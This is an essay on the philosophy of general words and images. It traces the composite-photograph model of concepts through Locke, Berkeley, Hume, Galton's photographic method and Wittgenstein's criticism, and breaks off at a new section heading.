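# General words and general images: the composite-photograph model of concepts and the case against meaning as image

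## The question: what a person gains in learning a general word

A general word such as "leaf" applies to a great many things, but people usually learn it from very few of them. Suppose a father shows his daughter an oak leaf, a maple leaf and an ivy leaf, and says "leaf" each time. A week later she picks up a ginkgo leaf, which is fan-shaped and unlike any of the three, and calls it a leaf without help, but does not call the feather beside it a leaf. She has learned something that goes beyond the three examples, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what it is.

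An old and rather natural answer is that she gained a general picture of a leaf, different from her memory of the oak leaf or the ivy leaf. It formed as the particular leaves piled up in her mind, much as a photographer can expose many faces on one plate and get a single blurred face that belongs to nobody. The picture comes up when she hears the word, and she checks new things against it. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge, described this account in the 1930s to attack it. The comparison with a composite photograph was by then more than fifty years old.

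"Leaf" is a general term, a word that applies to many things, unlike a proper name such as "Vesuvius", which people have given to one thing. The extension of a general term is everything to which it correctly applies. The extension of "leaf" includes the leaves on every tree now standing, the leaves that rotted last winter and next spring's leaves. The girl has encountered almost none of these, so what she gained at the park can't be the extension itself. Anyone who can think of things as leaves has the concept of a leaf. This definition is deliberately minimal because the dispute is about what having a concept consists in. A mental image is a conscious, picture-like experience of something the person isn't perceiving at the moment, such as many people report when asked to picture their kitchen.

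According to the image theory, understanding a word consists in having the right mental image. The composite model is a version of this theory in which the right image is a generic image, a single image that stands for a whole kind and which the mind makes by superimposing images of instances.

### Locke and the idea with the differences left out

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke asks why most words in any language are general when everything that exists is particular. He gives three reasons why they have to be. First, nobody could remember a separate name for each thing. Some commanders could reportedly call every soldier in their army by name, but Locke points out that no one has tried to name every crow overhead or every leaf. Second, such names would be useless in conversation, since a listener who had never come across a particular leaf would not know what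 the speaker meant by its name. Third, knowledge grows by sorting things into kinds, which a list of individual names does not do.

People need general terms, and Locke uses ideas to explain how terms become general. An idea, for him, is whatever the mind has before it when it thinks. A word becomes general when speakers use it as the sign of a general idea, and an idea becomes general when the mind strips away the time, the place and anything else that ties it to one individual. Locke calls this abstraction and illustrates it with a small child. Her first ideas are of her nurse and her mother, and he compares them to pictures that represent only those two women. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and in other ways, so she forms an idea of what they all share and names it "man". Locke insists that she adds nothing in doing so. She takes her complex ideas of Peter,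 James, Mary and Jane, drops what is peculiar to each, and keeps what is common to all. If she also drops the human shape and some other properties, and keeps a body with life, sense and the power to move itself, she has the idea of an animal. By dropping more, she reaches the ideas of living thing, body, substance and finally being.

On this account, a person looking at the leaves in the park would discard the oak's rounded lobes, the maple's points and the ivy's gloss, and keep what remained. It is hard to say what the remainder would look like, and most of the account's problems start with that difficulty.

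In an earlier chapter, *Of Discerning, and other operations of the Mind*, Locke describes someone who sees in chalk or snow today the colour she saw in milk yesterday, attends to that appearance alone, and calls it "whiteness". The mind stores such appearances, he writes, as "the standards to rank real existences into sorts". Each is a pattern, and a thing falls under the name if it agrees with the pattern. On his later account, a ring counts as gold because its colour, weight and other qualities conform to the idea to which people have attached the word "gold", whatever the ring's hidden inner constitution may be. On this view, the idea determines the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. Locke accepts the awkward consequence that two people can have different ideas under one word, because people put these ideas together for themselves. He holds, for example, that what is covetousness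 to one man is not covetousness to another. Even with "man", he reports, people had debated whether some newborns fell under the word, and so whether to feed and baptise them.

The passage that made the theory notorious comes much later, in the chapter *Of Maxims*. Locke argues there that children know particular truths long before they know any general principle, and he uses the triangle to show how much effort a general idea takes. He says the general idea of a triangle must not be the idea of one with a right angle or one without, nor of one with three equal sides, only two, or none. It must be "all and none of these at once". He concedes that this is something imperfect that cannot exist, an idea in which the mind combines parts of several inconsistent ideas.

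The method used with Peter and Jane, omitting details, would produce an idea of a triangle with unspecified angles, whereas this one combines inconsistent parts into a jumble that has all the angles in it. *Locke's Triangles* (1988) argues that in this one place Locke saw what his views about simple ideas implied for his account of abstraction, and that the many readers who have treated the triangle as a slip or foolish rhetoric have misread it. Whichever reading is right, the composite model retains both methods, and they do not fit together easily.

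### Berkeley's objection

George Berkeley (1685–1753), an Irish philosopher and later a bishop, replied by examining his own imagination. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he reports that he can imagine a man with two heads, the upper half of a man joined to the body of a horse, or a hand apart from the body. But any hand he imagines has some particular shape and colour, and any man he imagines is tall, short or middle-sized. He can picture things separately only if they could exist separately, as a hand could exist without the rest of the body. He cannot picture motion without a moving thing, or a stature that is neither tall nor short nor in between, because neither could exist.

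Berkeley then turns to the triangle. He quotes Locke's description at length and asks readers to check whether they have, or could get, an idea that matches it. *Locke's Triangles* notes that Henry Lee had already made much the same attack in 1702.

Berkeley adds an argument about children. If forming general ideas takes pains and skill, people must do this work at some time. Adults are not aware of doing it, so it would have to happen in childhood, and he finds it hard to believe that two children must tack together "numberless inconsistencies" before they can chatter about sugar-plums and rattles. A defender of Locke can fairly reply that children do the work without noticing, as they learn to balance without noticing how. But Locke said that his account needed no proof beyond people's observation of themselves and of the ordinary workings of their minds, and self-observation cannot support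 a claim about an operation that nobody notices.

The objection to Locke assumes that an idea is something like a picture. Connolly, in *Berkeley and Locke*, traces the disagreement to this point. Berkeley ties ideas very closely to perceptual content, while Locke also lets them carry content that isn't perceptual. If Locke's idea of a triangle is closer to a grasp of a definition than to a picture, it can leave the angles open, just as a sentence can. Berkeley remarks that the definition of a triangle as a flat surface bounded by three straight lines leaves open its size, its colour and the proportions of its sides. He distinguishes keeping a word to one definition from making it stand everywhere for one idea. So the objection may not apply to Locke, but it does apply to anyone who holds that the girl in the park has a picture of a leaf of no particular shape.

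Berkeley still thinks general thought is possible. He argues that a particular idea becomes general when someone makes it stand for all other particular ideas of the same sort. For example, a geometer showing how to cut a line in two draws a black line an inch long. This line is itself particular, but the geometer uses it in the proof to represent every line, so his proof holds for lines in general.

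Berkeley himself raises a question about this. If someone proves on a right-angled triangle with two equal sides that the angles add up to two right angles, how does she know that the result holds for triangles of other shapes? He answers that the right angle and the equal sides are never mentioned in the proof. The drawing has them, but no step depends on them, so the proof would also work for a triangle without them.

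This is a good answer about proofs, but it is less complete as an account of what a learner gains. Berkeley concedes that a person can consider a figure merely as triangular, without attending to its particular angles, and he denies that this requires a special abstract idea. But to do this, a person must know which of the figure's features matter to its being a triangle. That knowledge seems very similar to what the girl was trying to learn about leaves. Berkeley locates generality in how a person uses the picture rather than in the picture itself, and he says little about how she learns to use it that way.

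Berkeley moves further from the image theory when he discusses ordinary reading and talk. He says people mostly use names as they use letters in algebra, where each letter stands for a particular quantity but nobody has to think of that quantity at every step. In his view, people believe in abstract ideas because they assume that every name has one precise and settled signification, and then look for an object that fits it. More than two centuries later, Wittgenstein would also blame the idea of a general picture on habits of language.

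### Hume adds a habit

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought Berkeley had made one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years, and he set out to supply what Berkeley's account lacked. *Of abstract ideas*, a section of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), begins with a dilemma. The general idea of a man has to represent men of all sizes and qualities. It seems able to do so only by containing all of these at once, which looks beyond any mind's capacity, or by containing none in particular. Philosophers had chosen the second option.

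Hume gives three arguments that an image in the mind is always an image of something particular. First, the mind can separate only what it can distinguish, and nobody can distinguish the precise length of a line from the line itself. Second, ideas are fainter copies of sense impressions, and we never sense a quality without some definite degree. Hume says an impression can seem confused because it is faint or unsteady, but it still has a definite degree. Third, everyone agrees that a real triangle with no precise proportion of sides and angles is absurd, and what is absurd in reality cannot be the object of a clear idea.

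Hume tries to explain how a particular image can stand for many objects. A person notices that several objects resemble one another and gives them all the same name, whatever their other differences. Repetition builds up a custom, Hume's word for a habit of mind. After that, hearing the name brings one of the objects to mind in all its detail and revives the custom. The other objects are present "only in power", meaning that the person is not picturing them but is ready to call up any of them as needed.

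In Hume's example, someone hears "triangle" and imagines an equilateral one. She then says that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other, which is true of the triangle she has in mind. The scalene and isosceles triangles she had overlooked immediately "crowd in upon us", as Hume puts it, and she sees that the statement is false. The custom brings these other triangles to mind; the picture of an equilateral triangle could not have corrected her. Hume says that false reasoning often arises when the custom fails to bring up such counterexamples.

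A paragraph later, Hume makes a more damaging observation, though he presents it as support for his theory. The same image, an equilateral triangle an inch high, can serve a person who is talking about figures, straight-sided figures, regular figures, triangles or equilateral triangles. These five terms have different extensions, and each sets off a different habit, but the picture is the same for all of them. If this is right, inspecting the picture could not reveal which of the five the speaker was talking about.

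Hume admits that he cannot fully explain the habit. He offers analogies, such as that a person can reason about the number 1,000 without having an adequate idea of it, and that the opening words of a poem can bring back the whole. But he says that the ultimate causes of such mental acts are beyond explanation, and he writes of "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" that collects the right ideas at the right time. The habit also depends on resemblance, and in a note he denies that things must share a separable feature to resemble one another. Blue is more like green than it is like scarlet, yet these are simple colours with no common part to extract, so Locke's instruction to keep only what is common would leave nothing.

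### The leaf in the *Blue Book*

The *Blue Book*, which Wittgenstein dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, opens with the question "What is the meaning of a word?" He advises them to ask first what an explanation of a word's meaning looks like, because he thinks the bare question leads people to look for an object that is the meaning. He also proposes studying very simple uses of language, which he thinks clears up much confusion. In one, a grocer receives a slip with "six apples" on it, finds the label that matches the word "apple", and counts up to six, taking one fruit from the shelf for each number.

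He says that "our craving for generality" makes it hard to work in this way, and he names four sources of it. The first is the tendency to look for something common to all the things that fall under a general term. He thinks that people treat a property as if it were an ingredient, so that beauty would be in beautiful things as alcohol is in beer and wine. His counterexample is games, which he compares to members of a family with overlapping likenesses. The second source is the one he illustrates with the leaf. The third is a confusion between two senses of "mental state", and the fourth is the prestige of science, with its method of bringing many phenomena under as few laws as possible.

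In the leaf passage, Wittgenstein describes a temptation to think that someone who has learnt the term "leaf" now has "a kind of general picture" in his mind, distinct from any picture of a particular leaf. On this view, the teacher showed him various leaves only to produce that general image in him. Wittgenstein accepts that the learner sees what the leaves have in common, if this means only that he can name some shared features when asked. But people are inclined to go further and suppose that he has something like a visual image containing only those common features. Wittgenstein adds in brackets "Galtonian composite photograph", a reference to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who made such photographs and had himself likened general ideas to them.

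The remark in brackets recalls Locke's two ways of forming a general idea. An image that contains only what is common to all leaves is made by omitting the features that differ. A composite photograph is made without deliberately omitting anything, and the features that most of the sitters share come out strong while the rest come out faint, so a person could believe in one sort of image and not in the other.

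Wittgenstein then connects the general picture with the broader idea that a word's meaning is an image or some other thing correlated with the word. He traces this idea to the habit of treating all words as if they were proper names, and to confusing a name's meaning with its bearer, the person or thing it names.

The passage contains little argument. Wittgenstein says where a belief comes from, but a belief with a disreputable origin can still be true. He does not name Locke, Berkeley or Hume there, and his target is more an idea he expects his listeners to find tempting than a doctrine in a book.

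The entry after the leaf distinguishes two senses of "mental state". One is a state of consciousness, such as toothache, which the person who has it feels. The other is a state of a hypothetical mechanism, which a theory posits to explain what a person does. Wittgenstein says that the usual view of how someone comes to grasp the general idea "leaf" confuses the two. The general image seems convincing partly because we think of it as both familiar, like a conscious image, and lasting, like a mechanism. But conscious images come and go, and the girl still understands "leaf" when she is asleep. A hidden mechanism could last through the night, but nobody has observed one and found that it contains a picture.

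### Three claims in one model

The composite model joins three claims, which people often accept or reject as a package:

1. The formation claim: the generic image comes about through the superimposing of images of instances.
2. The application claim: a person applies the word by comparing things with the image and seeing whether they match.
3. The meaning claim: the image is what the word means, so that to understand the word is to have the image.

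The formation claim concerns the history of the girl in the park, the application claim concerns what she does when she picks up the ginkgo leaf, and the meaning claim concerns what her understanding is. The main rival to the meaning claim is Wittgenstein's suggestion, earlier in the *Blue Book*, that if anything is the life of a sign, it is the sign's use. A word's use is roughly how speakers of the language apply it, explain it, correct one another over it and combine it with other words.

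Locke and Hume had already disagreed about these claims. Locke says we sort things by whether they agree with a pattern, which is close to the application claim, but he usually says we form the pattern by leaving out the features that differ between particular things, not by superimposing images of them. Hume accepts that a general word typically brings an image to mind, but he thinks the image is of one individual and that habit enables us to apply the word to others.

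Even Berkeley's objection is weaker against the composite model than it seems. He denied that anyone can form a mental picture of no particular kind. But a composite photograph is a particular picture, with a definite shade of grey at every point, and a blurred mental image might be particular in the same way. Someone could accept everything Berkeley reported about his own mind and still hold that the girl has a blurred leaf in hers. That person would then have to explain how one blurred picture stands for the oak, the ivy and the ginkgo, which is a question about how the picture is applied.

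For the same reason, refuting one of the claims does not refute the others. If images never form by superimposition, the girl might still get her generic leaf from a drawing in an alphabet book and check new things against it. If images do form as the model describes, she might have a blurred image of a leaf and never consult it, as a man can recognise his wife without looking at the photograph of her in his wallet. And even if she does sort leaves by comparing them with an inner picture, the picture might be only her instrument for applying the word. A birdwatcher can identify every wren he sees from one plate in a field guide, but few people would say that the plate is what "wren" means.

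## How a composite photograph is made, and why it became a model of the mind

The formation claim holds that a generic image forms when images of instances pile up on one another. The claim appeals partly because Francis Galton found a way to do this with photographs in the late 1870s, and it worked surprisingly well. He soon proposed that the mind makes its general ideas in much the same way. How far the photographs support this proposal depends on what happens on the plate and on how much the photographer has to do beforehand.

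### Eight faces on one plate

Galton wanted to know whether convicts' faces fell into types, and Sir Edmund Du Cane, the Director-General of Prisons, had helped him get a large collection of their portraits. In a passage of memoir that Art and Medicine reprints, Galton recalls that he first merged pairs of portraits, with "more or less success", in a stereoscope, a viewer that shows one picture to each eye. Then he remembered how one magic-lantern picture can fade smoothly into another on the same screen, and realized that he could photograph the overlap.

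In *Composite Portraits, Made by Combining Those of Many Different Persons*, a paper he read in 1878, Galton describes a simpler procedure. He starts with portraits of about the same size and pose. He lays a slip of brass over each face, with a hole in it crossed by two threads. He turns the slip until one thread cuts both pupils and the other halves the distance between them, then pricks two pinholes through the portrait's card. When he hangs all the portraits on the same pair of pins, one in front of another, the eyes line up, and the noses and mouths line up "nearly enough".

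Suppose Galton has eight portraits, and a good copy of any one would need an eighty-second exposure. He uncovers the lens for ten seconds on the first portrait, covers it, takes that portrait off the pins, and repeats this with each of the others. By the end the plate has had its eighty seconds, and he develops it. The print shows a face that nobody has, though Galton says no one glancing at it would doubt that it was a likeness of a living person.

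The arithmetic is simple. At any point on the plate, the light from the eight portraits adds up. Say that at the point where the corner of the mouth falls, the portraits have brightnesses of 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 8 in some unit. These add up to 40, and ten seconds of each gives a total exposure of 400. Eighty seconds of a single portrait with a brightness of 5 would also give 400, and 5 is the mean of the eight numbers. The same holds at every other point. If *n* portraits share a total time *T* equally, the exposure at a point is

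(*T*/*n*) × (sum of the *n* brightnesses there) = *T* × (mean brightness there).

So the composite is the mean of its components, worked out separately for each point. (Strictly, the mean is of the exposures. A plate does not darken in exact proportion to the light it receives, so the print shows the average a little distorted.)

Giving the portraits unequal exposure times produces a weighted mean. In a family composite, Galton wanted each brother or sister to count four times as much as each cousin. With five siblings, five cousins and a total exposure of a hundred seconds, each sibling gets sixteen seconds and each cousin gets four.

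Galton tested whether the plate adds up light in this way. In *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development* (1883), which reprints his papers on the method, he reports that a thousand brief exposures had practically the same effect as one exposure a thousand times as long. He also drew a cross inside a circle on a square card, stuck a disc of a different tint at each end of the cross, and put one black dot between two of the arms. He photographed the card four times on one plate, giving it a quarter turn each time, so that each disc position received all four tints in a different order. In the composite, the cross was sharp, the four discs had exactly the same tint, and there were four very faint dots, one between each pair of neighbouring arms.

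A feature that occurs in one component out of four, like the faint dots, stays at about a quarter of its strength. In a composite of a hundred, a feature from a single component would still be there at a hundredth of its strength, but too faint to see.

The blur also shows how much the sitters differ. If the edge of the jaw falls at the same place in five of the eight portraits, a millimetre to the left in two, and a millimetre to the right in one, the composite has a band instead of a line, with five-eighths of the full darkness in the middle, two-eighths on the left and one-eighth on the right. The more the sitters' jaws differ, the wider the band. Galton compares this to the shot marks on a target, which cluster more tightly around the bullseye when the marksmen are better.

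This works for outlines, where each sitter contributes a line of about the same darkness and only its position varies, but not for a single point taken alone. Because the plate records only the total, a mid-grey point could come from eight mid-grey points or from four black ones and four white ones.

### The sorting that comes first

In his lecture "Generic Images", given at the Royal Institution in April 1879, Galton says that a generic portrait requires a group whose members cluster around a common centre. A composite of portraits that don't cluster is, he says, "monstrous and meaningless".

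In the chapter *Composite Portraiture* of his 1883 book, Galton says that when he took a small bundle of portraits at random, he could generally sort them into about five groups. In four of the groups, the portraits were similar enough to make fairly clear composites. The fifth held faces too different to combine. He sorted the portraits by eye before he exposed any plate, and the four composites were clear partly because of this sorting.

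A clean composite needs a pile of leaves with no feathers in it, so something has to sort the leaves first. This is awkward for a theory of how people form general ideas, because the composite is supposed to explain how the girl in the park comes to group leaves together and leave feathers out. If she sorts them herself, she can already do a large part of what the composite was meant to explain.

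A defender of the composite model can reply that the girl doesn't have to sort the leaves, because her father does it for her when he says "leaf" for the oak, the maple and the ivy and says nothing for the feather. I think this reply succeeds for words that someone teaches by pointing at examples.

The father does not hang the leaves on pins, though. Faces suit Galton's method because every face has two pupils, and lining those up nearly lines up everything else. Leaves could be lined up by the stalk and the tip, but a ginkgo leaf is a fan without much of a tip, a clover leaf has three leaflets, and the girl sees all of them at different distances and angles. To stack them usefully, she would have to know which part of one leaf corresponds to which part of another. An 1888 proposal, which Art and Medicine's *Composite portraiture* reprints, takes such preparation further by reshaping every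 portrait to the same average proportions and straightening the lopsided faces before combining any of them. That would surely give a sharper composite, because most of the differences would be gone before the first exposure.

The second limit is that, as Galton found, a single portrait "will assert itself unduly in the result" if it has sharp outlines, looks unlike the rest or is under a stronger light. He dealt with this by putting the sharp portrait slightly out of focus, removing unusual faces and evening out the light.

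Sometimes one face seemed to dominate a composite only because of how the viewer saw it. Friends told Galton that one face had obviously overpowered the others, and then disagreed about which one. *Inquiries into Human Faculty* describes a case in which somebody remade a composite without the face that seemed to prevail. The result was much the same, because the rejected face was close to the average of the rest. For the 1878 paper, an engraver copied a composite of three men without ever having seen their separate portraits. Galton thought the composite resembled all three equally, but the woodcut was exactly like one of them. He reasonably took this as proof that the composite was a true combination, but it also means that a person can look at an average of three faces and see one man.

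Galton's first composites combined photographs of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, and the composite faces looked better than the individual ones. He wrote that the "villainous irregularities" had disappeared and the common humanity underneath remained, so the composites showed the man who is liable to fall into crime, not the criminal. In the discussion after the paper, Hyde Clarke pointed out the problem with this result. He said the process had removed the criminal characteristics and left an average, when Galton had wanted a distinctive type.

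To check that a composite showed something real about a group, Galton compared composites of different batches from that group. In 1879 he reported that three composites from entirely different sets of criminals were "as alike as brothers". But averages of different batches from almost any population come out alike, as Galton himself says about men's heights. To show that there is a criminal face, he would have had to compare these composites with composites of men who had committed no crime. Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite* describes how compositing made his groups, which included criminals, Jewish schoolboys and Royal Engineers, look like biological kinds. Nearly any group of similar portraits produces a plausible face, so a plausible face is poor evidence that the group is a natural one.

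Galton had better grounds for another use of the method. He combined six medals of Alexander the Great, hoping for a truer likeness, because he reasoned that each artist makes different mistakes and that these disappear in the combination. Since all the medals depict the same man's face, their average may well be closer to it than any single medal. A composite of leaves has no such original to approach, because an oak leaf is not an inaccurate copy of a general leaf.

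### Two classes with one composite

Even when the pictures are perfectly aligned and none dominates, averaging loses information that matters for telling kinds apart. As a toy example, suppose a picture is a row of five cells, each dark (1) or light (0), and there are two classes with three pictures in each.

| Class | Pictures | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| One: a bar of fixed width that moves | 11100, 01110, 00111 | 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3 |
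| Two: a centred bar that changes width | 11111, 01110, 00100 | 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3 |

In both classes the first cell is dark in one picture out of three, the second in two, the third in all three, the fourth in two and the fifth in one. The composites are therefore identical. The variance in each cell is also the same for both classes, because a cell that is always either dark or light has variance *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is its mean. This is 2/9 for each of the four outer cells and 0 for the middle one.

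Suppose someone has stored only these composites and spreads and must classify the picture 11111. It belongs to class two because its bar is five cells wide. But her stored composite and spread are the same for both classes, so no rule for comparing the picture with them could tell her which class it belongs to.

The averaging removed the information about which cells go dark together. In class one the first and last cells are never both dark, while in class two they are either both dark or both light. The composite contains only an average for each cell, so it doesn't show how the two are related.

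The example also distinguishes an average from what is common to every picture, which people often confuse. Galton does so in "Generic Images" when he says that all that is common remains and all that is individual tends to disappear. Only the middle cell is dark in every picture, yet the composite has some grey in all five cells. If we keep only what every picture has in the same place, we get 00100, which is not in class one. If we keep each cell that is dark more than half the time, we get 01110, which belongs to both classes. The three pictures in class one all have exactly three dark cells side by side, but this is a property of the arrangement, not of any single cell.

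If the three bars in class one are slid until they lie on top of one another, their composite is a sharp bar three cells wide. If the bars in class two are pushed against the left-hand edge, their composite becomes 1, 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, so the two classes now look different. A defender of composites might therefore say that the pictures in class one were badly aligned. But whoever slides the bars has already decided that width matters and position doesn't, which is exactly what a learner needs to find out about class one.

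She could also store a list of which cells tend to go dark together and use it to tell the classes apart without any sliding. But the list would help because it isn't a composite picture, so the defender would be giving up the idea that the picture itself distinguishes the classes.

All this counts against a claim that Galton makes for his method. He calls it "pictorial statistics" and says in "Generic Images" that composites are much more than averages. He likens them to the large statistical tables from which people calculate averages, because they include all the material. Each component does leave a trace, as the thousand brief exposures showed. But nobody can recover the components from the composite alone, the way they could read the rows of a table. The two sets of bars produced the same composite, so in this respect a composite is closer to an average than to the table behind it.

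### From the plate to the mind

Galton linked his photographs to mental images from the start. In 1878 he wrote that a composite shows what a man with an exceptional gift for pictorial imagination would see in his mind's eye. Even the best artists fall short of this, he added, because striking cases bias them, and no two artists agree on a typical form.

The word "generic" came from the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley. In *Hume* (1879), his book on the philosopher, Huxley likens forming a general idea to photographing six sitters on one plate. He calls the result a generic portrait, as opposed to a specific portrait of any one of them. He suggests that animals have such ideas too. A dog that barks furiously at a beggar but lets a well-dressed man pass may have a generic idea of rags and dirt, associated with aversion, and another of good broadcloth, associated with liking. On his account, words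 come later. People repeat a word together with a group of impressions until neither can come to mind without the other, and he thinks that no Englishman can think of the word "dog" without at once having the corresponding idea.

The dog is a good example of sorting without language, but it isn't evidence for composites. Its barking shows that it treats ragged strangers alike. It would bark the same way without a blended picture if each beggar reminded it of one particular beggar, or if it had acquired a habit of the kind Hume described.

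Galton opens his lecture "Generic Images" (1879) by suggesting how the brain might blend memories. When a sense impression excites a group of brain elements, he says, the group becomes "tender", and something else can then easily return it to a similar state, which produces a memory. If a single cause excites several such groups at once, it produces a blended memory. His example is a picture of a mountain and a lake in a country we have never visited, which often gives us a vague sense of having seen much of it elsewhere. We can't say where, because our memories of other places have blended.

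This suggests an explanation of recognition as well as memory. The picture seems familiar because it fits the blend, much as two portraits on the same pins coincide. The girl would likewise recognize the ginkgo leaf as a leaf because it matches her composite closely enough. But we would expect the same vague familiarity in a person who had several separate memories of lakes and was faintly reminded of each. The sketch of the brain, which was speculation in 1879, also contains nothing that corresponds to the pins that align the portraits.

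By 1883 Galton doubted whether "abstract idea" was the right phrase in many of its uses, and he proposed "cumulative idea" instead. The change is substantive, because Locke's child forms a general idea by taking features away, whereas the photographer makes a composite only by adding images.

Somebody had objected that our so-called generalisations are mostly representative cases. On this view, a person who thinks of a dog in general is remembering one dog, which stuck in her mind because she saw it clearly, it was unusual, or she was in a receptive mood. Galton replied that he had "exactly the same difficulties with the composites", where a sharp or unusual portrait could also dominate the image.

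That answer is clever, but if a well-balanced image and an image of one vivid dog both support the analogy, it is hard to see what a person could report about her images that would count against it. The photographic remedies don't carry over either. Galton could throw a sharp portrait out of focus because he stood outside the apparatus and had seen the portraits one by one. Nobody is in that position with a person's idea of dogs, so nobody can make the same correction when one dog dominates it.

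Galton was gloomy about the mind's composites. In a longer version of "Generic Images", quoted at length in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, he says that they are too blurred, that faint and incongruous imagery crowds their background, and that strange events weigh far too heavily in them. He calls the mind "a most imperfect apparatus for the elaboration of general ideas" and says people should trust counted figures over general impressions. So he used the photograph partly as a standard that people fail to meet. The composite model of concepts needs the mind to do better than this, since the girl in the park does fairly well with leaves.

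Galton thought his composite photographs were general images and so refuted the philosophers who had said such images were impossible. The Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton, repeating an old objection to Locke, had argued that an image adequate to the word "man" would have to be male and female, tall and short, and fat and thin all at once. Galton replied that Hamilton would have written very differently if he had seen the composites and known some statistics. But he conceded that if "man" includes women and children, the only possible generic picture is a very blurred one, "such as a child might daub with a paint-brush". To make a good one, he would have to confine himself to a narrower group, such as the adult males of one race.

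The dispute looks like a draw, or perhaps slightly worse than that for the image theory, although Pearson, himself a statistician, thought Galton had demolished an imposing dogma. Berkeley could have accepted the photographs without changing his view, since each is still a particular picture. Galton's concession also covers a large part of our vocabulary. People easily understand "man" in the sense that includes women and children, as well as "animal", "tool" and "furniture", whose extensions are far more mixed. If a clear generic image is available only for narrow, uniform classes, then understanding these words can't consist in having one. Pearson partly recognizes this in a footnote, where he allows that the dispute depends on how narrow a class the general idea has to cover.

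Galton's experiments on himself suggest the same thing. He wrote 75 words on slips of paper, uncovered them one at a time, and noted the first couple of ideas that each word brought up. He went through the list four times, at intervals of about a month. He had difficulty with "carriage". Carriages can be two-wheeled or four-wheeled, open or closed, and in all sorts of positions, and he had "an obscure sense of many alternatives that cannot blend together". When he narrowed the idea to a landau, a type of carriage, coming down the street to the door, a blended image of many landaus formed without hesitation.

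This is about the best first-hand evidence for generic images that Galton gives, but it includes a counterexample. He plainly understood "carriage", since he could list the kinds of carriage that would not blend, yet he had no generic image of one. The reports come from one man who already believed in blended images, and his wider survey of other people's imagery concerns a separate question. Even by his own account, the image came easily only after he had narrowed the class and fixed the viewpoint.

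The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave the composite a more modest role. In a manuscript of the 1890s, he considers someone who judges that it is raining. Peirce suggests that this person has a mental composite photograph of all the rainy days he has experienced. But the composite supplies only a likeness, and the judgement needs two other things. Something has to pick out today from all other days, which a picture of rainy weather can't do, and the thinker has to perform a mental act that marks today as rainy. A person could therefore have a perfect composite of rainy days without having judged anything, just as someone can own a photograph of rain without claiming that it is wet outside.

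### Wittgenstein's composite of four faces

Wittgenstein made a composite himself, combining his own face with those of his three sisters. According to the University of Cambridge, he made it in the mid-1920s with his friend Moritz Nahr, a photographer, following Galton's technique but with little interest in genetics. (Open Culture's *The Photography of Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2012) wrongly describes Galton, who died in 1911, as a collaborator.) Wittgenstein kept the picture in an album he carried with him, and *Family Resemblance, Composite Photography, and Unity of Concept* (2005) relates that people at first took it for a photograph of a woman, possibly a relative. Galton's friends and the engraver had also mistaken a composite for a picture of one person.

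A few years later he used the composite to help an audience understand what he took ethics to be about. In the Lecture on Ethics, given in Cambridge in 1929, he offered several more or less synonymous expressions instead of one definition, hoping to produce the effect that Galton produced by photographing different faces on one plate. In the passage reproduced in The Philosophers' Magazine's *conference briefing the wittgenstein archive*, he says that a collective photograph could show his listeners the typical Chinese face. If they look through the synonyms in the same way, they should see the characteristic features they all share. *Ethics, Language and the Development of Wittgenstein's Thought in Ms 139a* discusses an early draft that lists the expressions he had in mind, among them "value", "good", "great", "right" and "sense of life".

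Wittgenstein used the composite as a helpful comparison in 1929 and as a label for a mistake in the *Blue Book*, four or five years later. The two uses are closer than they seem. In the lecture he puts examples side by side and relies on his listeners to notice how they are related. He does not say that they will end up with a blended image of value, or that such an image is what the word "good" means. Giving examples like this is a way of teaching someone a word, and in the leaf passage he has no objection to showing a learner several leaves. He objects to the further step of treating the learner's understanding as a picture left behind by the examples.

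The lecture assumes that all the expressions share some features, but the *Blue Book* drops that assumption for words such as "game", whose instances have overlapping likenesses. A composite represents such likenesses poorly. For example, the three-cell pictures 110, 011 and 101, where 1 marks a dark cell, each share a dark cell with each of the others, but no cell is dark in all three. Their composite is an even grey, 2/3 in every cell, and nobody could guess from it that the pictures had any pattern.

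Open Culture quotes Michael Nedo, the keeper of the Wittgenstein archive, as saying that Galton wanted to work out a single probability, whereas Wittgenstein saw the family photograph as a summary in which "all manner of possibilities are revealed in the fuzziness". It is hard to establish from the photograph whether Wittgenstein thought of it that way in the 1920s, because the same print can be seen as an average of four siblings or as a display of how they differ. Someone who doesn't know how it was made could even take it for a portrait of one person.

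## Why a picture does not settle what it applies to

Suppose the blending goes perfectly, and the girl in the park now has a clear composite image of a leaf in her mind. According to the application claim, she picks up the ginkgo leaf, compares it with this image, finds that they match and calls it a leaf. People do sometimes work like this, as when they hold a paint card against a wall. But they already know to compare the colours and to ignore that the card is small, flat and made of paper. The card doesn't supply this knowledge, and it is not obvious how a mental image could.

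### A blurred image is one more image

The American psychologist and philosopher William James discussed generic images in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in response to Huxley's passage about the six sitters. He objected that a blurred picture is just as particular as a sharp one. An out-of-focus photograph of a single oak leaf may look exactly like a composite of a dozen oak leaves. If blur made a picture general, that photograph of one leaf would be a general idea.

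James thought that either kind of image could stand for a class as long as the thinker takes it to do so, which is close to what Berkeley had said about the geometer's black line. He described this taking as a feeling, a fringe of dim relations around the image that lead towards other images not yet in focus. This explains how two people could picture the same leaf and think about different things. But if the fringe is only another part of what the thinker experiences, we still have to explain why it points her towards leaves and not towards green things, just as we did with the image.

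Berkeley, Hume and James all assume that an image is always particular. Porto (2023), in *Singularity and Visual Perception*, argues that Wittgenstein came to reject a similar assumption about seeing. A photograph is a particular thing, so there is always more to specify about it. But on Porto's reading, it stops making sense at some point to ask for more detail about a visual impression, leaving a general description that nobody can make more exact. Porto is writing about perception, but if mental images are similar, the girl's leaf might have veins without having any definite number of them.

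This would weaken the old objection that nobody can form an indeterminate image, but it does little to show that an image settles what it applies to. The phrase "a leaf with some veins" also leaves the number of veins open, and a person could still use a picture that fits this phrase as a sample of leaves, of veined things or of one kind of leaf.

### One green oval

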